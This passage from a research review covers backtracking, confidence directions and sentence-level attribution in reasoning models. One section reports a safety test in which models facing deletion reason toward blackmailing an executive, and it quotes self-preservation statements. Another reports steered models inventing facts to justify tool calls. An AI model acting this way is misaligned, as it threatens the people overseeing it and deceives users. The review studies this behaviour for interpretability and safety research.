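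The 76 percent recovery is weak evidence about backtracking. For the four ORZ pairs, the most common types of steering were calculating, breaking down or setting up the problem, and stating the answer. Self-checking was among the three most common types only for QwQ and two of the distills, where recovery was low. The ORZ-32B hybrid did backtrack in one published example, where it rejected its first answer of 1 as too low and tried particular values until it found the correct answer, 17.

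Olmo provides clearer evidence that a base model can check its own work. When its responses opened with "Okay", 97 percent contained phrases such as "let me double-check", compared with 5 percent when they opened with "To". Wang and colleagues traced this to synthetic reasoning traces that Olmo's developers had included late in its base training, 83 percent of which began with "Okay". The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. With the "Chicken" opening, the retrained model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 percent without the replacement. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that Ward and colleagues could not steer into backtracking. An ability that reinforcement learning appears merely to uncover may therefore have come from imitating reasoning text earlier in training.

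## Confidence and the choice between stopping and checking again

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied the moment just after a model proposes an answer, when it can accept the answer or check it again. They hypothesised that the model keeps an internal estimate of its confidence and stops checking once that estimate is high enough.

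### Proposing the same answer several times

The researchers used three 32B reasoning models: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and an R1 distill. The questions came from five test sets, three in mathematics and two multiple-choice sets covering science and general knowledge. For each question they sampled four rollouts, each a complete chain of thought up to its answer.

The researchers counted a sentence as an answer proposal if it contained an answer and the model could plausibly have stopped within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" would qualify, but "Maybe the answer is 12" would not. A language model acting as judge listed every answer in a rollout and then picked out the sentences that proposed one. When the researchers labelled 60 rollouts themselves, they agreed with about 89 percent of the judge's choices.

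Between 84 and 89 percent of rollouts contained only one distinct answer. In those rollouts, Olmo proposed its answer 8.6 times on average, Qwen 6.0 times and the distill 4.7 times. The next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar after 52 to 62 percent of the proposals that weren't the last, compared with less than 2 percent of the last ones.

Once a model was ready to propose an answer, it seldom went on to propose a different one. It may still have considered other possibilities, because these counts leave out hedged guesses and any alternatives that the model rejected while working towards its first proposal. They also leave out rollouts that reached no answer within 32,768 tokens, in which the model may have been especially undecided.

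### A direction for confidence

To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues added an unfinished sentence after each proposal: "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then calculated the average of the digits the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\, P(d)$$

They split the proposals at the median into high-confidence and low-confidence groups. They computed a confidence direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the added sentence. For comparison, they built a stopping direction from activations at the end of the proposals themselves, subtracting the average for earlier proposals from the average for final ones.

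Adding the confidence direction at the last token of a proposal made a backtracking word less likely, and subtracting it made one more likely. The table shows the difference between adding and subtracting, first for the probability of a backtracking word and then for stated confidence.

| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, stopping direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, stopping direction |
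|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 59 points | 56 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65 points | 64 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1 distill 32B | 74 points | 81 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction therefore controlled backtracking about as well as a direction built for that purpose, but the stopping direction barely changed stated confidence. The two directions are also nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.028 in the layers around the best site for steering backtracking, and never exceeded 0.122.

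The logit lens suggests how such different directions could have the same effect. In Olmo, adding the confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless", and subtracting it promotes words such as "questionable". Adding the stopping direction promotes the start of the marker that ends the chain of thought, and subtracting it promotes "However" and "But". The confidence direction's effect on backtracking peaks in the middle layers and then declines, while the stopping direction stays effective through the last layers. One explanation is that the middle layers represent confidence and later layers use it to choose the next word, while the stopping direction acts more directly on that choice. If so, changing the model's confidence would change the next word, but making "But" less likely wouldn't make the model more confident.

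The stopping direction's failure to change confidence is weaker evidence for this account than the confidence direction's success. The researchers added the stopping direction at the end of the confidence question, where the model is about to write a digit. A vector that mainly promotes or suppresses words such as "But" would have little effect there. Adding the vector at the proposal and then asking the model for its confidence would be more informative.

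Two controls tested simpler explanations of the confidence direction. The first tested whether it only encodes how likely the next word is to be "Wait". A direction built only from differences in that likelihood had little effect on stated confidence, although it moved backtracking more than either of the other directions did. The second tested whether the confidence direction encodes how late a proposal comes in the rollout, because stated confidence tends to rise during a rollout. A direction built from high- and low-confidence proposals matched by position kept 89 percent of the effect on backtracking.

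### Longer and shorter reasoning

Changing one word might not affect the rest of the rollout, since a model prevented from writing "Wait" could still start checking a sentence later. Cheng and colleagues therefore steered every new token as the models continued from a proposal. When that proposal hadn't been the last in the original rollout, adding confidence shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed an average of 4.18 further proposals. Subtracting confidence lengthened the text by 2,511 tokens and added 4.75 proposals.

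In one competition problem, Olmo proposed the correct answer, 107, and immediately wrote that a smaller number might be possible. With confidence added, it wrote that it would go with 107 and stopped.

Accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 percentage points in these tests, but the researchers had chosen steering strengths that kept it close to normal. In Qwen, doubling the strength at which they subtracted the confidence vector lowered accuracy by 41 points. The vectors can change how long a model deliberates without much loss of accuracy, but only within a limited range of strengths.

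The researchers also steered weakly from the first token, without knowing where the proposals would come. This shortened responses by 8 to 20 percent and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's score on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference could be due to chance. Starting the steering after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but shortened responses by only 3 to 10 percent. The researchers suggest that added confidence does more harm early, when the model is making decisions that shape the rest of its reasoning.

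The text already written also influences when a model stops. Adding a confident restatement of the answer after a proposal made all three models more likely to finish soon, and this worked better than steering a single token. Even a neutral sentence, "So the answer is" followed by the answer, had some effect. Repeating an answer may therefore help end the reasoning.

### Confidence in ordinary reasoning

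Without steering, stated confidence is only weakly related to stopping. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 when they compared proposals within the same rollout, where 0 would mean no relationship. The highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57 rather than 1, because most proposals aren't final ones. In rollouts that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was almost exactly zero.

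In two of the three models, the internal confidence direction correlated with stopping more strongly than stated confidence did. The correlation between stopping and how far a proposal's activation pointed along this direction was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence on the same proposals. The activations in these two models seem to contain information relevant to stopping that the stated number doesn't capture. In the R1 distill, the direction's correlation with stopping was zero, even though steering worked well. The direction correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models.

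Unlike the distilled model, Olmo and Qwen had gone through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. Comparing these three models can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways.

Steering had a strong effect but the correlation was weak, much as Ward's team found that its backtracking direction could trigger backtracking but not reliably predict it. The single-token tests often used a vector as long as the average activation at that layer, which may change the activation much more than ordinary variation in confidence does. Models also sometimes stopped without sounding confident, writing that they had already spent a long time on the problem and would go with their current answer. High confidence may therefore be enough to make a model stop, but it isn't necessary.

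High confidence also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) asked models to read their own complete reasoning and judge whether the answer was correct. The models' judgments scored 0.512 at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What written backtracking changes

*ReasonOps* also examined what models do when they backtrack. Lee and colleagues collected 44,662 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks. They grouped sentences by their first three words, which produced seven types of move. They called one type backtracking, and it includes sentences with openings such as "wait no" and "wait let me".

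Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged 1,294 of these events in answers to GPQA science questions. In 85.4 percent, the reasoning model rechecked a single fact, claim or calculation and kept its method. It reopened a case or part of the problem in 12.8 percent, and abandoned its strategy in only 1.6 percent. Results were similar for sentences that introduced a hypothesis, such as those beginning "alternatively perhaps", so different wording doesn't explain why strategy changes were rare.

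This method could miss some changes. The judge was given the whole chain of thought but classified only the stretch from one backtracking sentence to the next. If a model gave up an approach gradually, over several sentences beginning with "Wait", each stretch might look like a local check. The 1.6 percent is also a share of events, and a long rollout can contain many. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted whole chains of thought and found a change of strategy in about 6.3 percent, although they mostly studied a 1.5B model.

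*First Try Matters* measured how often reflection changed a model's answer, using eight models and five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90 percent of the reflections between one proposed answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17 to 48 percent of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, the opposite of what an efficient checking procedure would do.

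### Whether the amplified behaviours predict success

If most checks change nothing, reasoning training may have increased behaviours that contribute little to accuracy. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this with 15,282 responses from 15 models, some of which also process images. GPT-4o marked whether each response showed any of nine behaviours. For each behaviour $b$, the researchers calculated its "lift", the difference in accuracy between responses with and without it:

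$$\mathrm{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and acknowledged uncertainty much more often than ordinary models. Self-correction appeared in 21 to 55 percent of their responses, compared with 3 to 15 percent for ordinary models. In language-only models, the lift was 12.4 percentage points for self-correction, 1.0 for hypothesis testing and −13.9 for acknowledging uncertainty. Well-calibrated confidence had a lift of 79.6 points, but it was no more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

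The calibration figure may be inflated because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it judged whether a response's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. Seeing that an answer was wrong may have made it more likely to label the response overconfident, and that alone would produce a large lift.

The low lift for self-correction is confounded by question difficulty, because models correct themselves more when they have made a mistake, and they make more mistakes on hard questions. Self-correction can therefore look unhelpful in comparisons across questions even when it is useful. To address this, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems. On the same question, responses with self-correction were 27 percentage points more accurate than those without it, close to the 31-point difference for calibration. Accuracy was almost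 the same whether or not a response acknowledged uncertainty. Among responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to reach the right answer.

These comparisons still don't prove that self-correction caused the success, since GPT-4o may have been more likely to label a revision as a correction when the final answer was correct. In image-based mathematics, the lift also fell from 30.0 points in a 2B model to 5.9 in a 32B model, so the benefit may be smaller in larger models. But the results suggest that self-correction, one of the amplified behaviours, is useful after a mistake.

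### Evidence that backtracking repairs errors

Planted errors provide a more direct test. Ordinary language models often fail to correct a mistake in their own output even when they can correct the same mistake in a user's message. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this "blind spot" at 64.5 percent across 14 open models and notes that adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3 percent.

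*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57 percent on the correction tests, or 90 percent with "Wait" added, while its reasoning version, R1, scored 91 percent. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B went from 5 to 79 percent when "Wait" was added, compared with 89 percent with reasoning turned on. Since the researchers added the word themselves, it must have caused the improvement, so a written "Wait" can start a real check, even if many have no effect.

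In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers inserted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into chains of thought. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its written reasoning and reached the right answer in 42.7 percent of cases on school-level problems and 81.9 percent on harder ones. R1 distills did so in fewer than 6 percent of cases on the school-level problems. In another 55 to 78 percent, their reasoning ended with the wrong result but their final answer was correct. Models can therefore repair some errors without visible backtracking.

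Models correct their own errors less often than planted ones. When the 8B distill's unaltered reasoning on the school-level problems ended with a wrong result, its final answer was right in only about one case in nine. A planted error contradicts something the model can easily calculate, but the model's own error may come from a misunderstanding that also affects the check.

Cheng and colleagues also tested natural errors. They selected wrong proposals on questions for which the model had found the right answer at some point in its rollouts, and let it continue from there. Without steering, it ended with the right answer in 16 or 17 percent of continuations. Adding confidence lowered this to between 11 and 15 percent, and subtracting confidence raised it to 18 or 19 percent. The differences were small but went in the expected direction in all three models. However, subtracting confidence,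 which led to extra checking, also made the models slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer.

The value of checking may depend on when it happens. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiments, models were generally less accurate when they spontaneously changed strategy. But when the researchers prompted a model to reconsider answers it had generated with especially high uncertainty, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. They measured uncertainty as the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. The models seem to have had a usable signal of when to reconsider, but not to have used it reliably without prompting.

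### A stopping rule with occasional revision

After the model proposes its first answer, most of this behaviour looks more like a stopping rule than a search. The model checks parts of that answer and stops when confidence and other signals favour stopping. Raising its confidence leads to fewer checks, and lowering it leads to more. Most rollouts contain no second proposed answer to compare with the first. The model may have settled on its answer even before proposing it, since probes can sometimes decode the final answer before the model has finished reasoning.

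The 11 to 16 percent of rollouts with more than one distinct answer come closer to search. In these, the model generates a candidate, rejects or doubts it, and produces another. But it could be examining candidates one at a time and keeping the first that seems good enough, without comparing them. If it does compare them, it should tend to return to an earlier answer when it was more confident in that answer than in the later ones. The average effects of steering confidence can't show whether the model compares candidates.

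If the models search at all, they probably do most of it before the first proposal. On harder problems, the models in *First Try Matters* used a larger share of their text to reach a first answer. Cheng and colleagues' counts of proposals don't include the approaches a model tries and discards before that answer.

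## Which sentences steer the rest of the reasoning

If a reasoning model makes its important choices before it first proposes an answer, some sentences in its chain of thought should affect the outcome much more than others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed three methods for finding these sentences, which they call thought anchors. One compares what the model goes on to write with and without a given sentence, and the other two use the model's attention.

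They mainly studied the 14B distill of R1. To find problems where a single sentence might change the outcome, they had the model attempt 1,000 mathematics problems ten times each and picked ten that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each of the ten, they took one chain of thought that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types, based on the categories of Venhoff and colleagues. Calculations made up 33 percent of the sentences, plans 16 percent, and "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking, 14 percent.

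### Comparing rollouts with and without a sentence

A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model just before and just after it, make the model answer immediately each time, and see how much the answers change. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations appeared to matter most. But this test undervalues plans, because a plan can determine the final answer without changing what the model would answer before carrying it out.

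They therefore let the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence $S_i$, they kept everything before it and sampled 100 rollouts from that point, so the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place and continued to an answer. They compared these with 100 rollouts that kept $S_i$ and continued from the next sentence. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is the difference between the two sets of answers:

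$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ stands for the answers with the sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ for the answers without it. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose 80 percent of the rollouts with a sentence end in the answer 19 and 20 percent end in the answer 20. Without the sentence, 30 percent end in 19 and 70 percent in 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

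The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning. A model that wrote "Let me convert it to decimal" may write "I'll work out the decimal value" on a second attempt. That rollout still contains the idea, so it can't show what happens when the idea is missing. The researchers used a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data. The estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass this filter.

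The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects a later one, $F$:

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i \to F) = P(F \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

$F$ "appears" if a rollout contains a sentence that closely matches it. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 187 − 98 = 89 and then wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points. Despite this influence, the final answer was wrong because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. The correct difference is 90.

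### From 20 bits to 19

Bogdan and colleagues' main example is the question of how many bits (binary digits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

The model began with the shortcut and concluded in sentence 11 that the answer was 20 bits. In sentence 12 it wrote that it should check this, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. Sentence 13 began, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". The share of rollouts that reached the right answer had fallen steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, but it rose sharply after sentence 13. That sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the chain. A test that made the model answer immediately did not detect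 this effect.

The model mentioned a leading zero when it expressed doubt in sentence 12, but this didn't improve its odds of answering correctly. The odds improved when it chose a method that didn't depend on the shortcut. Among five published alternatives to sentence 13, the two that converted the whole number led to the right answer. One that started with "The first digit is 6, which in binary is 0110" led to a wrong answer, even though it included the leading zero that causes the mistake.

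After sentence 13, the model calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal. This lies between $2^{18}$ = 262,144 and $2^{19}$ = 524,288, so it needs 19 bits. The model flagged the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the whole decimal calculation, and got the same result. It did not suggest that the extra bit was a leading zero until sentence 66. Most backtracking rechecks a single step, but here the model switched methods, and the old answer then served as a check on the new one.

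### Why plans rank above calculations

On average, sentences containing plans or uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than those containing calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in the 8B distill of R1.

The hexadecimal example suggests why. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, the arithmetic is largely fixed. If it leaves out one line of the calculation, it will probably write that line a sentence later and reach the same result. But when it chooses a method, it could continue in several ways that lead to different answers. In the resampled text, plans and expressions of doubt changed in meaning more often than calculations did.

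A calculation can be necessary even if it has low counterfactual importance. The model couldn't have reached 19 by this route without calculating 419,430, but that calculation scores low because the model would probably have done it anyway.

### Heads that return to a few sentences

The second method identifies attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention between all the tokens of one sentence and all the tokens of another, then calculated the average attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some had sharp peaks at particular sentences. The researchers measured these peaks with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

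The same heads tended to score high on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. These receiver heads attended most to sentences about planning, managing uncertainty and self-checking, and little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used this method on the 7B distill of R1 and also found that many of the highest-scoring sentences involved planning or self-reflection.

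Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter for reasoning by switching off heads in a model that normally solved 64 percent of a set of 32 problems. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads had no significant effect, whichever heads they chose. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 28 percent, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37 percent. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference appeared only after the researchers had removed more than a quarter of the model's heads, and removing that many does a lot of general damage.

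It is also unclear whether reasoning training strengthens these heads. In the 14B distill, receiver heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as in its base model. The 8B distill showed no such difference.

A sentence's position also affects its score. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but the sentences that follow it are closer on average, which raises it. Bogdan and colleagues reduced the second effect by ignoring nearby sentences. They found no sign that position explained their results, but they didn't fully correct for it.

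### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether that information affects the output. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in small models without reasoning training. They increased the models' attention to punctuation and to words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions hardly changed in GPT-2 and a 1B Llama model, and the effects in a third model roughly cancelled out. A large change in attention can therefore leave behaviour almost unchanged. However, they confirmed the increase only over short distances, and function words may work differently from whole sentences.

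Bogdan and colleagues' third method therefore intervenes on attention. The researchers kept the written chain of thought fixed and blocked every later token from attending to one chosen sentence, in all heads and layers. At each later position, they measured the log KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the block, then averaged these values over each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence produces a matrix that shows how strongly each sentence affects each later one.

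Blocking attention to a sentence isolates its direct effect, whereas resampling also includes indirect effects. If the model can no longer attend to sentence 13 of the hexadecimal example, it can still attend to the calculation that followed from it. In that example, blocking sentence 12, the decision to check the answer of 20 bits, had a strong effect on the later statement that the answer was 19. Blocking that statement affected the question of why the two answers differed. The explanation about leading zeros depended directly on sentence 12. The result 419,430 affected both the decision to check the conversion and the sentence confirming it.

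The model never saw text with a hidden sentence during training, so some of the measured effect could be a reaction to an unnatural input. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the results with those from resampling, which doesn't have the same problem.

### How far the methods agree

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Blocking and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 |
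| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. Blocking and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains, and receiver heads and resampling in 18. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between blocking and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The higher correlation for nearby sentences supports this, since direct effects should make up more of the total effect over short distances. But correlations around 0.2 are too low for one method to replace another for identifying which sentence mattered.

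The methods agree better on types of sentence. Both resampling and receiver heads rank plans and uncertainty management above calculations. They differ on self-checking, which gets a lot of attention from receiver heads but has low counterfactual importance in resampling. One would expect this if later sentences often refer back to checks that rarely change the answer.

### Ideas that return after removal

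Resampling a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how persistent ideas are. They resampled a sentence, looked for its idea in the new text, resampled again from wherever it reappeared, and counted the rounds until it stayed away. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They then calculated a stricter version of counterfactual importance that uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

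$$\mathrm{importance{+}{+}}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

They applied this to a safety test in which a model, acting as a company's AI assistant, learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. All types of sentence had fairly similar importance under the original measure, but plans, such as a decision to threaten to expose the affair, stood out as more important under the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome.

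This doesn't rule out an underlying drive for self-preservation. The prompt already included an instruction to consider how the model's situation affected its ability to pursue its goals, so a sentence about survival may have added little. Macar and colleagues also note that their method treats the model as a black box, and what the model represents internally may differ from what it writes.

The original measure failed to separate the types in this test, which also affects the earlier results on mathematics. If a model easily rewrites a missing plan or calculation, the original measure will underestimate its importance. The ranking in *Thought Anchors* could therefore change under the stricter measure.

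### Natural and unnatural edits

Many experiments on chains of thought insert sentences that the researchers wrote. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences that the model itself produced at the same point. They sampled many continuations and kept those that expressed the intended idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other chains of thought had little effect on average. Sentences sampled at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

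The model ignored 24 to 28 percent of the foreign sentences, compared with 11 percent of the sampled ones. One reason may be that a sampled sentence fits the context better. "However, that's speculative" is an objection to the particular plan the model has just described, while a general remark such as "But I'm not sure" is easier to ignore.

The pattern was different in mathematics, where the model ignored only 9 percent of handwritten insertions, compared with 32 percent of sampled ones. This fits the evidence that adding "Wait" can make a model correct an arithmetic error. Unnatural edits can therefore be strong enough to change a model's reasoning, but an edit that has no effect is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

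### Influence without an anchor

Some influences don't depend on any single sentence. Macar and colleagues gave the 14B distill multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from each question, added the first sentence of its chain, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

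The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers included more of the chain, usually with a gradual increase and no sudden jump at one sentence. Hinted chains also contained the word "Wait" 30 percent less often. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. In contrast, when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer to a false cosine, one number determined a specific step. Searching only for thought anchors would miss nudged reasoning, because each sentence contributes only a little.

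### Attribution without new rollouts

Resampling is expensive. With 100 rollouts per sentence, an average chain in *Thought Anchors* needs more than 14,000. AttriCoT, a method from IBM that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, needs only one forward pass for each unit of text. A unit is usually a sentence or line of the prompt or a paragraph of the response. The researchers delete one unit at a time, run the model on the remaining text, and record how likely it now finds each later unit. They then fit a linear model:

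$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau)$$

The left side is the log probability of response unit $y_t$, averaged over its tokens. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the influence of each prompt unit $x_s$ and each earlier response unit $y_\tau$. If the researchers delete only one unit at a time, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the drop in the log probability of $y_t$ when $y_\tau$ is missing.

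Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units, up to 20 percent of the earlier text, and measuring how much less likely each later unit became. On a set of school-level mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 percent higher than the better of two versions of the *Thought Anchors* blocking method, adapted to delete text. It also scored higher in almost all the other comparisons, which covered four reasoning models and five data sets. However, the test favors methods that predict drops in log probability, which AttriCoT measures directly. This put the blocking method at a disadvantage, because it uses KL divergence, which covers changes to all possible next tokens.

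In AttriCoT's results, a step's average influence was roughly flat through the middle of the chain and changed mainly at the two ends. The direction of the change varied, so there is no general rule that the first or last step matters most. In the 14B distill, influence fell towards the end on mathematics problems but rose on general knowledge and logic puzzles. In an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1, it fell at both the beginning and the end.

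A flat average in the middle doesn't rule out thought anchors there, because they could occur at different places in different chains. AttriCoT can also give a low score to a sentence that resampling identifies as a turning point, because AttriCoT measures how much the existing text depends on a sentence, while resampling measures what the model might have written instead. In the hexadecimal example, the model can probably still predict the next line of arithmetic if someone deletes sentence 13 but leaves the decimal calculation in place.

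### Influence through text and plans inside the network

None of these methods locates an internal plan. Resampling and AttriCoT work only with text, and the attention methods show which sentences the model uses but not what it represents internally when it uses them. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) comes closer to the internal mechanism. It found that only a small subset of written steps influenced the answer, and that a direction in the model's activations affected whether the model used a given step. But this finding is about steps the model has already written, so it doesn't show whether the model planned them.

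The rollouts provide some evidence that the decision to convert the number to decimal was not yet fixed when sentence 13 began. All the alternatives to that sentence followed the same text, so the network began each of them with the same activations. They differed only because the system picks tokens partly at random. If those activations had already fixed the decision, almost every rollout would have begun with that conversion, but some began by converting single digits. The network had given some probability to several approaches, and a random draw chose between them. As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, there were several candidates but no evidence that the network had compared where they would lead.

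## Answers and steps that can be read off before they are written

Resampling suggests that a model's choice of method can stay open until the model writes it down. But on some questions, researchers can predict a reasoning model's final answer from its activations long before the text states it, and sometimes before the reasoning begins.

Researchers have made three different claims based on such predictions. An answer is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's activations. The model is committed to the answer if further reasoning won't change it. The model has planned its steps if a representation of those steps, or of the answer they lead to, causes it to write them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model that retrieves the answer to a factual question immediately may still write several paragraphs that it hasn't planned.

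### A tool call before the first word of reasoning

Models that act as agents often have to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply directly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this decision can be decoded before the chain of thought starts. They used the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B and the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL, in which only some requests suit an available tool.

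A linear probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. It scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance. The score dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final one more than 80 percent of the time.

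The prompt could explain much of this early success, because it lists the available tools. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a tool call is unlikely from the start. A probe that detects this mismatch would predict the decision well even if the model had not yet decided.

The researchers also built a difference-of-means vector from activations recorded before the reasoning began. They report that steering with it reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on When2Call changed 62 percent of its decisions, and steering it away changed 49 percent. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

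However, they added the vector while the model read the prompt and throughout generation, so it was still active when the model made its final choice. The experiment shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that its value before the reasoning determines it. Adding the vector only before the first reasoning token would test this better. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning on, and with reasoning off, the same steering towards a tool call changed only 29 percent of decisions. If the decision were already fixed before the reasoning, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference.

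When steering changed the decision, the chain of thought often gave reasons for the new decision. In one example, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered, it reasoned that the volume function must be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100.

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified these changes. They agreed on a category for 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering was away from tool calls, the main difference was longer and more hesitant reasoning in 18 of the 27 changed decisions on which the judges agreed.

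### Easy answers and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought. It tests them on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, using questions from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall.

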